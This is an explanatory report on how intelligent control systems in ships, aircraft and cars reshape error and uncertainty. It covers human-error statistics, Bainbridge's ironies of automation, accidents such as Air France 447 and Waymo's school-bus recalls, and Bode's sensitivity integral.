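# How intelligent control systems change error and uncertainty in ships, aircraft and road vehicles

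## What intelligent control, error and uncertainty mean

An intelligent control system steers, brakes, navigates or avoids collisions by optimising towards a goal or by applying a model learned from data. Older automation, such as a standard autopilot, follows fixed rules written by engineers. Deep learning fits many-layered neural networks to large sets of examples. The US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that engineers are now applying it in self-driving vehicles, avionics, and unmanned aircraft and underwater craft, where a wrong action can kill people.

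Supporters expect the new controllers to remove error and uncertainty from transport, while sceptics expect both to reappear elsewhere. "Error", "uncertainty" and "risk" are often used interchangeably, which makes the dispute hard to follow, so this section defines them first.

### The control loop

Every automatic controller repeats one cycle: it senses, estimates, decides and acts. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a controller that observes some physical variables through sensors, tracks how they change over time, and computes actions that actuators, such as a rudder motor or a brake, turn into physical effects. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, divides the cycle in nearly the same way. In its code for autonomous ships, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its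 111th Session* (2026), a control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying out that decision.

Outsiders tend to overlook the estimation step. It is needed because sensor readings contain noise, and often no sensor directly measures what matters, such as whether the ship ahead has begun to turn.

A ship's heading autopilot uses a compass to measure the heading. Software smooths out the swing that each wave causes and estimates how fast the ship is really turning. A rule converts the result into a rudder angle, and the steering gear moves the rudder. An aircraft's altitude hold works the same way. The computer estimates height and rate of climb from air pressure, works out whether the nose should go up or down, and moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail.

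Rueß and Burton (2022) use automatic emergency braking in cars as their running example in *Safe AI*. Software turns raw sensor data into a list of nearby cars and cyclists, each with a position, a bounding box and a motion vector. If a decision module then judges that a crash is coming and that the driver may no longer be able to prevent it, the system overrides the driver and brakes. Braking at the wrong moment can also do severe harm, so a designer cannot set the system to brake in every doubtful case.

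### Rules, optimisation and learned components

The ship's autopilot is conventional automation. Its rule might read:

rudder angle = K₁ × (degrees off course) − K₂ × (rate of turn back towards it)

An engineer chooses the two constants. With K₁ = 1 and K₂ = 10 seconds, the autopilot applies 5 degrees of rudder when the ship is 5 degrees off course and not yet turning. When the ship is 4 degrees off and swinging back at 0.3 degrees a second, the autopilot applies 4 − 3 = 1 degree. Anyone who knows the rule can work out beforehand what the autopilot will do. According to Pinto, this kind of control is dependable when engineers have a good model of the vehicle, its surroundings stay within set physical limits, and the controller predicts only a short time ahead.

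An optimising controller uses a cost function, a formula that scores every possible course of action, instead of a rule for each situation. A ship might compare a few dozen tracks for the next ten minutes, score each one as a × delay + b × fuel + c × closeness to other ships, and follow the track with the lowest score. People choose the weights a, b and c, and Pinto points out that such weights encode human preferences, for example about how safe a choice should be. The controller then calculates the manoeuvre, which nobody has chosen in advance, using an internal model of the world and predictions that become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

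A learned component, often a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data rather than a written specification. The most common method is supervised learning, in which developers collect images with labels such as "pedestrian" and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. The network can then classify new images. No one can check it against a written description of a pedestrian, because none exists, and its performance may drop when traffic differs from the training images, a difference engineers call distribution shift. In reinforcement learning, as the National Academies explain, a system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. This produces a control law that maps observed states directly to actions, so decision-making can be learned as well as sensing. When Rueß and Burton wrote in 2022, learning was used mostly for sensing and more traditional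 software did the planning, with exceptions such as an experimental Nvidia car that used one network from end to end.

Intelligent control covers optimising controllers and learned components. It includes a car with learned camera software and a hand-written braking rule, because the network's output determines when the rule applies. It excludes the standard autopilot and altitude hold. This distinction affects how to weigh evidence, because an accident with a standard autopilot can reveal a good deal about how people work alongside automation but almost nothing about neural networks.

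### Degrees of automation

Control systems also differ in how much of the task they take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a body of transport engineers, sets out the usual scale for road vehicles. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 upward the system performs the entire driving task. Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, which is what happens when the system cannot continue safely. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the system brings the car to a safe stop by itself. Levels 1 to 4 apply only within an operational design domain, the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which the system is meant to work. Level 5 has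 no such limits.

IMO's *Autonomous shipping* sets out the four degrees of autonomy that IMO used when it reviewed its treaties for autonomous ships: a crewed ship with some automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with crew aboard, a remotely controlled ship without crew, and a fully autonomous ship. The degrees do not form a hierarchy. IMO noted that one ship could operate at several of them during a single voyage, and the 2026 code refers to modes of operation, autonomous or remote, with or without people aboard.

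Neither scale measures how intelligent the controller is. Emergency braking may use a neural network, but it has no SAE level because it intervenes only briefly and the driver keeps driving. According to SAE International, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. They were doing so long before deep learning became practical. The levels also describe the intended division of labour, which may differ from the actual one. For example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver.

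### Error, uncertainty and risk

Accident investigators take much of their vocabulary for error from the British psychologist James Reason. He defined an error as a planned action that fails to achieve its intended result for some reason other than chance. Errors can be slips, lapses or mistakes. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person carries it out wrongly, as when a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. In a lapse, the person forgets something, as when a pilot omits to set the flaps before take-off. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when a ship's officer judges that a ferry will pass astern, holds course as intended, and hits it. A machine that holds a set course perfectly prevents slips at the wheel but doesn't prevent an officer from choosing the wrong course.

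Reason also sorted errors by when they cause harm. An active failure is an error by whoever is in control just before the accident, and the term can also cover a machine in control. A latent failure is an error in design, training, maintenance or management that goes unnoticed until conditions expose it. If a car does not brake for a cyclist at night, that is the active failure. The latent failure may have happened three years earlier, when a team assembled training images with hardly any cyclists after dark.

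The terms "slip" and "mistake" fit machines less well because a machine has no intentions. It is more natural to judge a machine's errors against what its designers wanted. IMO defines failure as the loss of an item's ability to perform its specified function. This definition suits a burst hydraulic pipe but suits a neural network poorly, because the network can misread an image while every part of the system is in working order. Road engineers address this problem with a separate standard, ISO 21448, which the National Academies describe as covering the risks of a system that operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities. A fair comparison with human drivers has to count both breakdowns and errors made by a system in working order as failures.

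Uncertainty also has two forms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation in the world, such as Pinto's example of thermal noise in a sensor, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. If a pedestrian steps out in front of one car in a hundred at a crossing, a planner who doesn't know that frequency can estimate it by watching, but it remains a matter of chance whether a pedestrian will step out in front of the next car. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true frequency and n is the number of cars observed. It is about one percentage point after 100 cars and a tenth of a point after 10,000.

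The line between chance and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on what one can measure. Pinto mentions mechanical properties that vary because no factory controls its process exactly. Such variation in brakes is chance across a fleet, but a mechanic with a test bench can find the value for a particular car. The extreme case of epistemic uncertainty is conditions that nobody thought of when writing the specification. Rueß and Burton call the resulting gaps "ontological" uncertainties. These are especially difficult to deal with because nobody can deliberately collect data about a situation nobody has thought of.

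Risk is distinct from both error and uncertainty. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The simplest version multiplies the frequency of each kind of accident by its average harm and adds up the products. A helmsman's slip in an empty ocean is an error that adds almost no risk. Risk can also be low whether or not there is much uncertainty about it. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect about 25,000 years to pass before a fatal accident. People can state that rate with some confidence because airlines make so many flights. A new type of vehicle might be even safer, but no one could show that for years.

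### Does control reduce uncertainty or reshape it?

The first of the two rival claims is that intelligent control lowers the number of accidents for the same journeys in the same conditions, and so lowers the uncertainty over whether a journey will end in an accident. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, makes a version of this claim in its advice to the public, which says that once a car drives itself, the person behind the wheel is no longer part of the "chain of events" that ends in a crash. The argument rests on the large share of accidents that investigators attribute to people.

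The second claim is that intelligent control changes which failures happen and what causes them, so it replaces part of the uncertainty it removes with another kind. Rueß and Burton argue that designers turn to machine learning because sensor data are noisy and incomplete, but that the learning algorithms then bring in "yet another class of uncertainties".

NHTSA describes the promise of a technology, not a measured result, and taking the driver out of the chain still leaves in it the people who design, train and maintain the system. Rueß and Burton don't report a measurement either. They call their text a thought outline and say that many of its claims still need to be substantiated or disproved. IMO uses both ideas in its code for autonomous ships. In the preamble, it says that autonomy and remote operation may change operational risks, including by creating new problems between people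 and machines. The code aims to reduce those risks to the level expected of a conventional ship.

There is no inconsistency in that. The claims would exclude each other only if failure could change in just one way, and it can change in at least five, each of them independently of the rest:

1. How often failures occur. A fleet could have the same mix of failures as before and half as many of them.
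2. Which kinds occur. Crashes from drowsiness could give way to an equal number of crashes from misread images.
3. Who or what makes them. The same missed red light might be the error of a driver, of a piece of software, or of a distant worker who gives the vehicle advice.
4. How far they cluster. Take 1,000 vehicles, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing on any given day. The average is 10 failures a day. If the causes are separate, most days bring somewhere near 10. If all the vehicles share one software fault, there may be 1,000 failures on one day in a hundred and none on the other days. This is common-cause failure, and IMO wants designers to plan for events that may affect more than one system at the same time.
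5. How well anyone knows their rate. Two systems may both fail once in ten million miles when one of them has driven billions of miles and the other only ten million.

An invented example illustrates both claims. A city's taxis have 100 accidents a year with human drivers, caused by inattention, misjudged gaps and ice. The company replaces the drivers with an intelligent control system, and the taxis cover the same miles on the same streets. The next year they have 35 accidents, 20 of them of the old kinds. In the other 15, the software mistakes a figure painted on the back of a van for a pedestrian and brakes hard in moving traffic, which no human driver in the city had ever done.

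| Accidents in a year | Human drivers | Intelligent control |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 100 | 20 |
| New kind | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 35 |

Accidents are down by 65 per cent, so the first claim is true of their frequency. The second is also true, because 43 per cent of the remaining accidents are of a kind that did not exist before. The total alone does not show this new kind of accident, and a newspaper that reported only the painted vans would leave out the overall fall.

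Whether risk has fallen depends on how much harm the average painted-van crash does compared with the average familiar accident, which the table doesn't show. If the average familiar accident does one unit of harm, the old total was 100 units and the new total is 20 plus 15 times the harm of an average painted-van crash. Risk has therefore fallen if that harm is below 80/15, or about 5.3 units. Rear-end collisions at city speeds would probably be below this limit, but the same 15 crashes on a motorway might exceed it.

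The company's new figure is also proportionally less certain than its old one. If accidents happen independently of one another, a yearly count varies by roughly its square root. A count of 100 varies by about 10, or a tenth, and a count of 15 by about 4, or a quarter. The uncertainty would be greater if a single software update had caused all 15 crashes. The square-root rule would not apply, because the company would have seen one event rather than 15, and one event would tell it very little about the next year.

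## Does automation remove human error or move it?

The usual case for automating transport is a short argument:

1. Human error causes most accidents.
2. Automation takes the human out of the task.
3. The machine that replaces the human errs less.

If all three premises hold, accidents fall. *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, in which Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues compare experience at sea, in the air, on rail and on the road, lists fewer accidents among the claims people make for autonomous transport. The evidence on whether the machine errs less comes from crash records such as those of the robotaxi company Waymo, and how much such records can prove is a separate question. The claims about human error and about taking people out of the task need testing first, because if either is false the argument fails, however good the machine is.

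### Where the percentages come from

The figure for roads, 94 per cent, comes from one American survey. Investigators collected information at crash scenes between 2005 and 2007, and NHTSA reported the results to Congress in the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). The percentage became famous through a short statistical summary, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), which covers a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles.

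For each crash, the investigators identified a critical event, the one that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting over the centre line. They then assigned a single "critical reason" for that event to a driver, a vehicle or the surroundings. They assigned 94 per cent of the critical reasons to drivers and about 2 per cent each to vehicles and surroundings. The rest were unknown.

NHTSA defined the critical reason as the immediate reason for the critical event, and often the last failure in the causal chain. It warned in the same summary that readers should not take this for the cause of the crash. Suppose a driver comes round a bend at dusk, sees a broken-down lorry too late and hits it. The driver might have stopped in time if the street lamp had been working, the road authority had put up a warning sign, or the car's tyres had been less worn. But each crash is assigned only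 one critical reason, and the last failure was that the driver noticed the lorry late, so this crash would count among the 94 per cent attributed to drivers.

In a car with a human driver, the last failure before a crash is nearly always something the driver did or failed to do, because nobody else can still change the outcome. A count of last failures therefore partly reflects the driver's position at the end of the chain of events. This is easily missed when such counts are reported. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019) put the driver "at fault" in 94 per cent of crashes in its headline, although its text correctly repeated NHTSA's definition.

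In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reanalyzed the same survey. Its researchers estimated that a machine would avoid about a third of the crashes just by perceiving the road better than people do and never being drunk, ill or asleep. Many of the others involved choices, such as driving too fast for the conditions. An automated car would avoid those crashes only if its designers prioritized caution over speed.

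The claim that human error causes 75 to 96 per cent of shipping accidents comes from a paper Anita Rothblum wrote for the US Coast Guard around 2000. She collected studies from the early 1990s, each about a different kind of accident. The 75 came from fires, explosions and ships striking fixed objects, and the 96 was the upper estimate for collisions between ships. Rothblum wrote that human error caused these accidents "at least in part", but people who repeat the range tend to leave that out. Some writers trace another common figure, 80 per cent, to a research board in 1976. Wróbel (2021) looked for the source of that figure in *Searching for the origins of the myth*, whose title calls it a myth.

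The share of accidents attributed to human error also depends on how far back an analyst looks. In one breakdown of ship accidents, human action was the main factor in 67.1 per cent. Including the human contributions behind accidents attributed to equipment failures, other vessels and hazardous materials raised the total to more than 81 per cent. An analyst who went back far enough could attribute nearly every accident to human error, since people design, build and maintain everything aboard. But that would be a poor reason to remove the crew, because errors made in the shipyard would remain.

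In aviation, the usual figure for accidents involving human error is 70 to 80 per cent. The psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who developed a widely used classification of pilot error, gave that range for accidents caused "at least in part" by human error. Boeing has published figures attributing about 80 per cent of accidents to people and 20 per cent to machines, roughly the reverse of the early days of flight. The human share can rise without pilots making more errors if mechanical failures become less common. If 80 of 100 accidents come from mechanical failure and 20 from human error, and better engines cut the mechanical failures to 5, the human share rises from 20 to 80 per cent while the number of human errors stays the same.

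None of these percentages includes the accidents that people prevent. If a ship's engineer notices a failing pump and shuts it down, the accident that was avoided does not appear in an accident database. Hoem and colleagues warn that autonomy may create new types of accident that the person in control used to prevent. The marine engineers' institute, IMarEST, similarly points out in *Common misunderstandings about the human element* that removing a person from a system also removes part of the error checking.

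In a hypothetical example, ships on one route have 1,000 dangerous equipment faults a year, and their crews catch all but 10 in time to prevent an accident. The crews' own errors cause another 90 accidents, so an investigator would correctly report that human error caused 90 per cent of the 100 accidents. The owners then replace the crews with a controller that never makes a navigational error but catches only half of the faults. The 90 accidents disappear, but 500 faults now end in accidents instead of 10. If the controller caught 99 per cent of the faults, as the crews did, only 10 accidents would remain. The investigator's figure is the same in both cases, so the owners can't tell from it whether automation will raise accidents from 100 to 500 or cut them to 10.

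NHTSA's survey is good evidence that people contribute to most accidents, but it does little to show how many accidents would still happen if automation replaced them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the best-known criticism of the idea that automation takes people out of the task. She wrote about conventional automation, mostly in industrial plants but also on flight decks.

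Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and wants to automate as much as possible. The designer is human too, so design errors become a new source of trouble. The operator also keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an odd collection that includes the hardest ones.

Apart from those leftover tasks, the operator now has two jobs. One is to watch the automation. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. A designer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If the designer installed the computer because it decides faster and uses more data than a person can, the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge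 whether the results look acceptable.

The operator's other job is to take over when the automation fails. Manual skill fades without practice. An operator who has only been watching must also work out during the emergency what the vehicle is doing and what it will do next, which someone steering by hand would already have a sense of. A good controller can make taking over harder by hiding a developing fault. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot may keep the aircraft level by applying more and more opposite control. The pilots see a steady horizon until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, and by then the aircraft is difficult to fly.

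So the operator gets less practice than before but has to deal with harder situations. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automation may therefore need the greatest investment in training. If an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly once in 10,000 flying hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will experience this about once in 12 years. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible.

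Her argument implies that errors will turn up in design, in monitoring and at the moment of handover, but not that there will be more of them. Accidents that match her description, like the next two, can show that the mechanism is real, but not how often it operates.

### Air France 447

The Airbus A330's autopilot and flight-control computers are conventional automation. On the night of 31 May 2009, an A330 flying as Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. Nearly four hours later, it was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit.

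Ice crystals then blocked the Pitot probes, small tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The computers disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched the flight controls to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

The engines and wings were in good order, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. The aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had kept the normal cruise pitch and engine power, but the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned a stall.

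The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on, so it stopped even though the wings were still stalled. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was correct, valid readings returned and the warning started again. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but did not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone aboard.

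Someone coding this accident for a database would record it as pilot error. In its final report of 2012, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, named the co-pilot's inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes, but it also examined the conditions that contributed to them. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable speed readings there. Probes had iced up on earlier flights, and the industry had been slow to act on the reports. In Reason's terms, pulling up was the active failure, and the probes and the lack of training were latent failures.

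More practice would only partly have fixed the weakness in this handover. The autopilot disconnected because it had lost reliable airspeed data, and the co-pilots had to take over without that data. A human fallback works best when the person has some information that the machine lacks. Here the co-pilots, in the dark and with alarms sounding, had less information than the autopilot had been receiving a minute earlier.

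However, crews kept control in the 13 earlier cases the BEA examined in which A330s and similar Airbuses had lost their speed readings in cruise. So this handover did not by itself make a crash inevitable, but it relied on crews to cope, as they usually did.

### HMNZS *Manawanui*

The pilots of Air France 447 knew that their autopilot was off, but the crew of HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand Navy survey and diving ship, did not know that theirs was on.

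On 5 October 2024 *Manawanui* was surveying the seabed close to a reef off the south coast of Upolu, in Samoa. The crew tried to turn away from the land, and when the ship did not respond they concluded that they had lost control of the thrusters, the swivelling propellers that drive and steer her. The thrusters were working, but nobody had disengaged the autopilot or checked whether the ship was in manual control. The autopilot, which was conventional automation, held *Manawanui* on her set heading, and she ran onto the reef, caught fire and sank the next day. All 75 people aboard escaped.

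The Navy's court of inquiry published its first findings that November and attributed the grounding to a series of human errors. Its full report, in April 2025, added shortcomings in training, planning, supervision and risk management. In Reason's classification, leaving the autopilot on was a lapse, and blaming the thrusters was a mistake. A crew without an autopilot could have made neither error in that form, because turning the wheel would have turned the ship. But a helmsman steering by hand for hours along straight survey lines would have made other errors, which the autopilot had prevented on every voyage until then.

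In most cars, pressing the brake switches off the cruise control. A ship's autopilot that similarly disengaged whenever somebody moved the manual controls would have let *Manawanui* turn. Aircraft designers have tried this, but it can also let crews switch off the automation by accident. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines 401 probably switched off the altitude hold by nudging the control column. They were busy with a faulty indicator light and didn't notice the aircraft descending into the Everglades.

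### The Waymo school-bus violations

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs driverless taxis. Their intelligent control systems include learned components and operate at SAE Level 4, so passengers never have to take over. Automation should be most likely to take people out of the task in cars like these.

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. In Austin, Texas, where cameras on school buses record passing vehicles, the school district had documented 19 such violations by late November. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district's lawyer as saying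 that one car drove past a bus "while the student was still in the road".

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to its own software. Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo did not specify how much of the new prediction method was learned.

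An old courtesy feature and a new way of predicting traffic together produced a violation, though no part had broken. According to Waymo, the violation had not appeared before the release. This is a clear example of a latent failure, because developers made the error weeks before a car passed a bus. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, describes the general pattern, in which human error moves from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, into the coding, where it is harder to deal with because it is latent.

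Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November. The incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 involved a different person's error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but has no enforcement powers, reconstructed the incident from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus heading west stopped on East Oltorf Street, a road with two through lanes each way and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance. While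 it waited, another vehicle went past on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, more than 1,000 miles away, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

Before the agent answered, the car had behaved better than the traffic around it. The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered wrongly or how much the answer affected what the car did next. Its account is preliminary, and by September 2026 it had not published a probable cause. But if the answer allowed the car to proceed, the human agent introduced an error instead of acting as a safeguard.

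If the agent wrongly answers "No" when the school bus's lights are on, the car may drive past children who are crossing the road, whereas a wrong "Yes" makes the car wait and annoys the drivers behind. Designers could therefore require two agents to answer "No" before a stopped car passes the bus. If each agent wrongly answered "No" once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000. In practice, both might be looking at the same unclear picture, in which case their errors would not be independent and the second agent would add much less protection.

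How often remote staff make errors is unknown, because companies don't publish how often those staff are consulted. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* summarises an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey in which seven American developers of automated vehicles all refused to disclose this figure. The delay on the link between vehicles and remote staff varied widely between companies. Waymo was the only one with remote staff overseas, and a substantial share of its remote staff had no US driving licence. These findings don't prove that remote staff do the job badly, but they do show that a "driverless" car can still depend on people outside it. Many staff may be needed at once, as happened when hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in a San Francisco blackout.

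Hoem and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which large American drones with remote pilots had 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with about one for aircraft with pilots aboard. The leading causes included badly designed displays and controls in the ground stations. The comparison is not quite fair, because drones were an immature technology and remote piloting is more demanding than responding to a query from a car. It still shows that human factors can contribute to accidents when the operator is outside the vehicle. Developers of crewless ships had paid little attention to this problem when Hoem and colleagues reviewed their projects in early 2021. The plans relied on operators ashore to step in, but none of the projects had built a control centre or worked out in detail how it would run.

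### Rarer errors, and errors that engineers can correct once

A supporter of automation can accept everything so far and still expect fewer accidents. Error that moves may also shrink. In the terms of the shipping example:

accidents after = accidents before − errors removed + errors moved + rescues lost

With the poor controller, the sum was 100 − 90 + 0 + 490 = 500. Bainbridge gave good reasons to think that the last two terms, errors moved and rescues lost, are above zero. She did not estimate their size, and three accident stories are not enough to estimate it. Assuming that the accidents are equally harmful, the automation is worth having if the errors it removes outnumber the errors moved and the rescues lost combined.

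In airline flying, automation has evidently prevented more harm from error than it has introduced. Hoem and colleagues credit aviation's extremely high safety partly to automation that gradually took over simple tasks, together with human-factors research, support from control centres and close study of small incidents. The very low rate of fatal accidents on commercial jets already includes those caused by failed handovers between automation and pilots. This evidence concerns conventional automation, which aviation had decades to adjust to.

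The other half of the reply is that engineers can correct a piece of software and install it in every car. When one driver learns to watch for school buses, other drivers don't learn from it, and nobody can order them all to stop misjudging gaps. Equipment can also be corrected across a fleet. After Air France 447, European regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of Pitot probe that had iced up.

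Waymo's recall was close to an ideal trial of this idea, because the company owns all the cars and updates them itself. It first recorded the fault on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next regular release. Waymo updated the whole affected fleet between 5 and 17 November, and it would be hard to retrain the same number of taxi drivers that quickly. The formal recall of 3,067 vehicles followed on 10 December.

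The error had reached the cars through the same channel, though. Waymo estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect, because they all had the August release or a later one. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so they drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. The school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. In an email on 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The safety engineer Philip Koopman reported that it had not (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

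The violations continued. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported a 20th citation in Austin after Waymo considered the fault repaired. By the middle of January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents it had identified came after the update was complete.

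The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the later period was much longer. By Waymo's account, the defective release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. Nearly a year then passed before the query opened, perhaps 35 weeks of it in school term. If NHTSA's count covers that whole time and the incidents divided evenly between the two periods, the weekly rate in term would have fallen by about three-quarters. If nine out of ten came afterwards, the rate would have more than doubled. Growth in the fleet would change both results. Outsiders cannot calculate which result is closer to the truth because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a reading of the filing by the small news site Bot Mutiny.

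Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. The event of 22 September, for example, which Waymo later recognised as the first of the series, led to no citation.

The correction may also have fully fixed the fault it was meant for. Waymo linked 12 citations to the August release, while Austin and Atlanta had together documented at least 25 violations by early December. Differences in counting may explain some of the gap, but the same behaviour can also have several causes. On 12 January the car stopped and sent a question to an agent in Michigan, who gave a wrong answer. The car apparently drove on because of that answer, not because it calculated that it was blocking the bus, and changing the prediction software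 would not correct the agent's mistake. An engineer can correct a design error in every vehicle with one change, but only after finding the right error, and there may be more than one.

Koopman counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. But Waymo's chief safety officer says in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. They may be measuring different things, since Koopman counts violations and the company stresses that none of its incidents involved a collision. Human drivers set a low standard. A survey for 2025 estimated that drivers illegally pass American school buses about 39.3 million times a year, and five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street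 that morning.

A reader replying to Koopman asked whether cars that drive worse than people in a few rare situations are worth accepting if deaths and injuries fall overall. Judged only by the total number of people hurt, they plainly are. However, Waymo could have protected children at bus stops without giving up its general safety record by keeping its cars away from school buses at certain hours, as the district asked, though it would have lost some fares.

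Later recalls show another limit to correcting an error once. In May 2026 NHTSA (2026) announced a recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems because the cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. In June NHTSA (2026) announced a recall of 3,871 systems because the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. In both notices the remedy was "currently under development". Waymo can update every car within days once it has a correction, but how long it takes to find one depends on the fault.

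## What feedback control can and cannot reduce

Control theory has one setting in which reducing error in one place forces an increase in another. The American engineer Hendrik Bode published this result in 1945, in work on amplifiers. It concerns feedback, which means measuring a deviation and then acting against it, as autopilots and cruise controls do. In the accident sums of the previous section, by contrast, the errors moved did not have to equal the errors removed.

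### The sensitivity function

Engineers treat a disturbance, such as a gust or a wave, as a mixture of swings at different frequencies. A swing at 1 radian per second (rad/s) takes about 6.3 seconds. At each frequency, the loop gain L is the correction that comes back for every unit of deviation, after passing through the sensors, the controller, the actuators and the vehicle. The deviation y that remains is the disturbance d minus that correction:

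y = d − L·y, and therefore y = d/(1 + L)

The factor S = 1/(1 + L) is the sensitivity function. Where its size, |S|, is 0.1, feedback reduces the vehicle's deviation to a tenth of what it would be without control. Where |S| is 2, feedback doubles it.

Feedback can increase the deviation because corrections arrive late, and L describes their timing as well as their size. If a correction nine times the deviation arrives on time, L is 9 and |S| is 0.1. If a correction half the size of the deviation arrives half a cycle late, it pushes in the same direction as the disturbance, so L is −0.5 and |S| is 2. A half-second delay is about a twelfth of a 6.3-second swing but half of a one-second swing, so feedback usually suppresses slow disturbances and amplifies some faster ones.

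S also measures how much an error in the model changes the controlled response. If a ship responds to its rudder 10 per cent more strongly than the engineer assumed, the controlled response changes by roughly 10 per cent times |S|.

### Bode's integral

Bode's result holds for a linear loop, one in which doubling the disturbance doubles the response. The loop must also have a relative degree of at least two, which means that L shrinks at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies ω. Real vehicles generally meet this condition, because their actuators and their own mass both respond slowly to fast commands. If the open loop (vehicle and controller with the feedback disconnected) is stable, every controller that keeps the closed loop stable satisfies

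∫₀^∞ ln|S| dω = 0

If the open loop is unstable, some deviations grow by themselves, and the right-hand side becomes π times the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles. The real part of each unstable pole is the rate at which the corresponding deviation grows. With a pole at 1 rad/s, a deviation grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second.

The logarithm makes halving and doubling cancel. In *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of his 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) compares the control designer to a ditch digger who moves dirt around but never gets rid of any.

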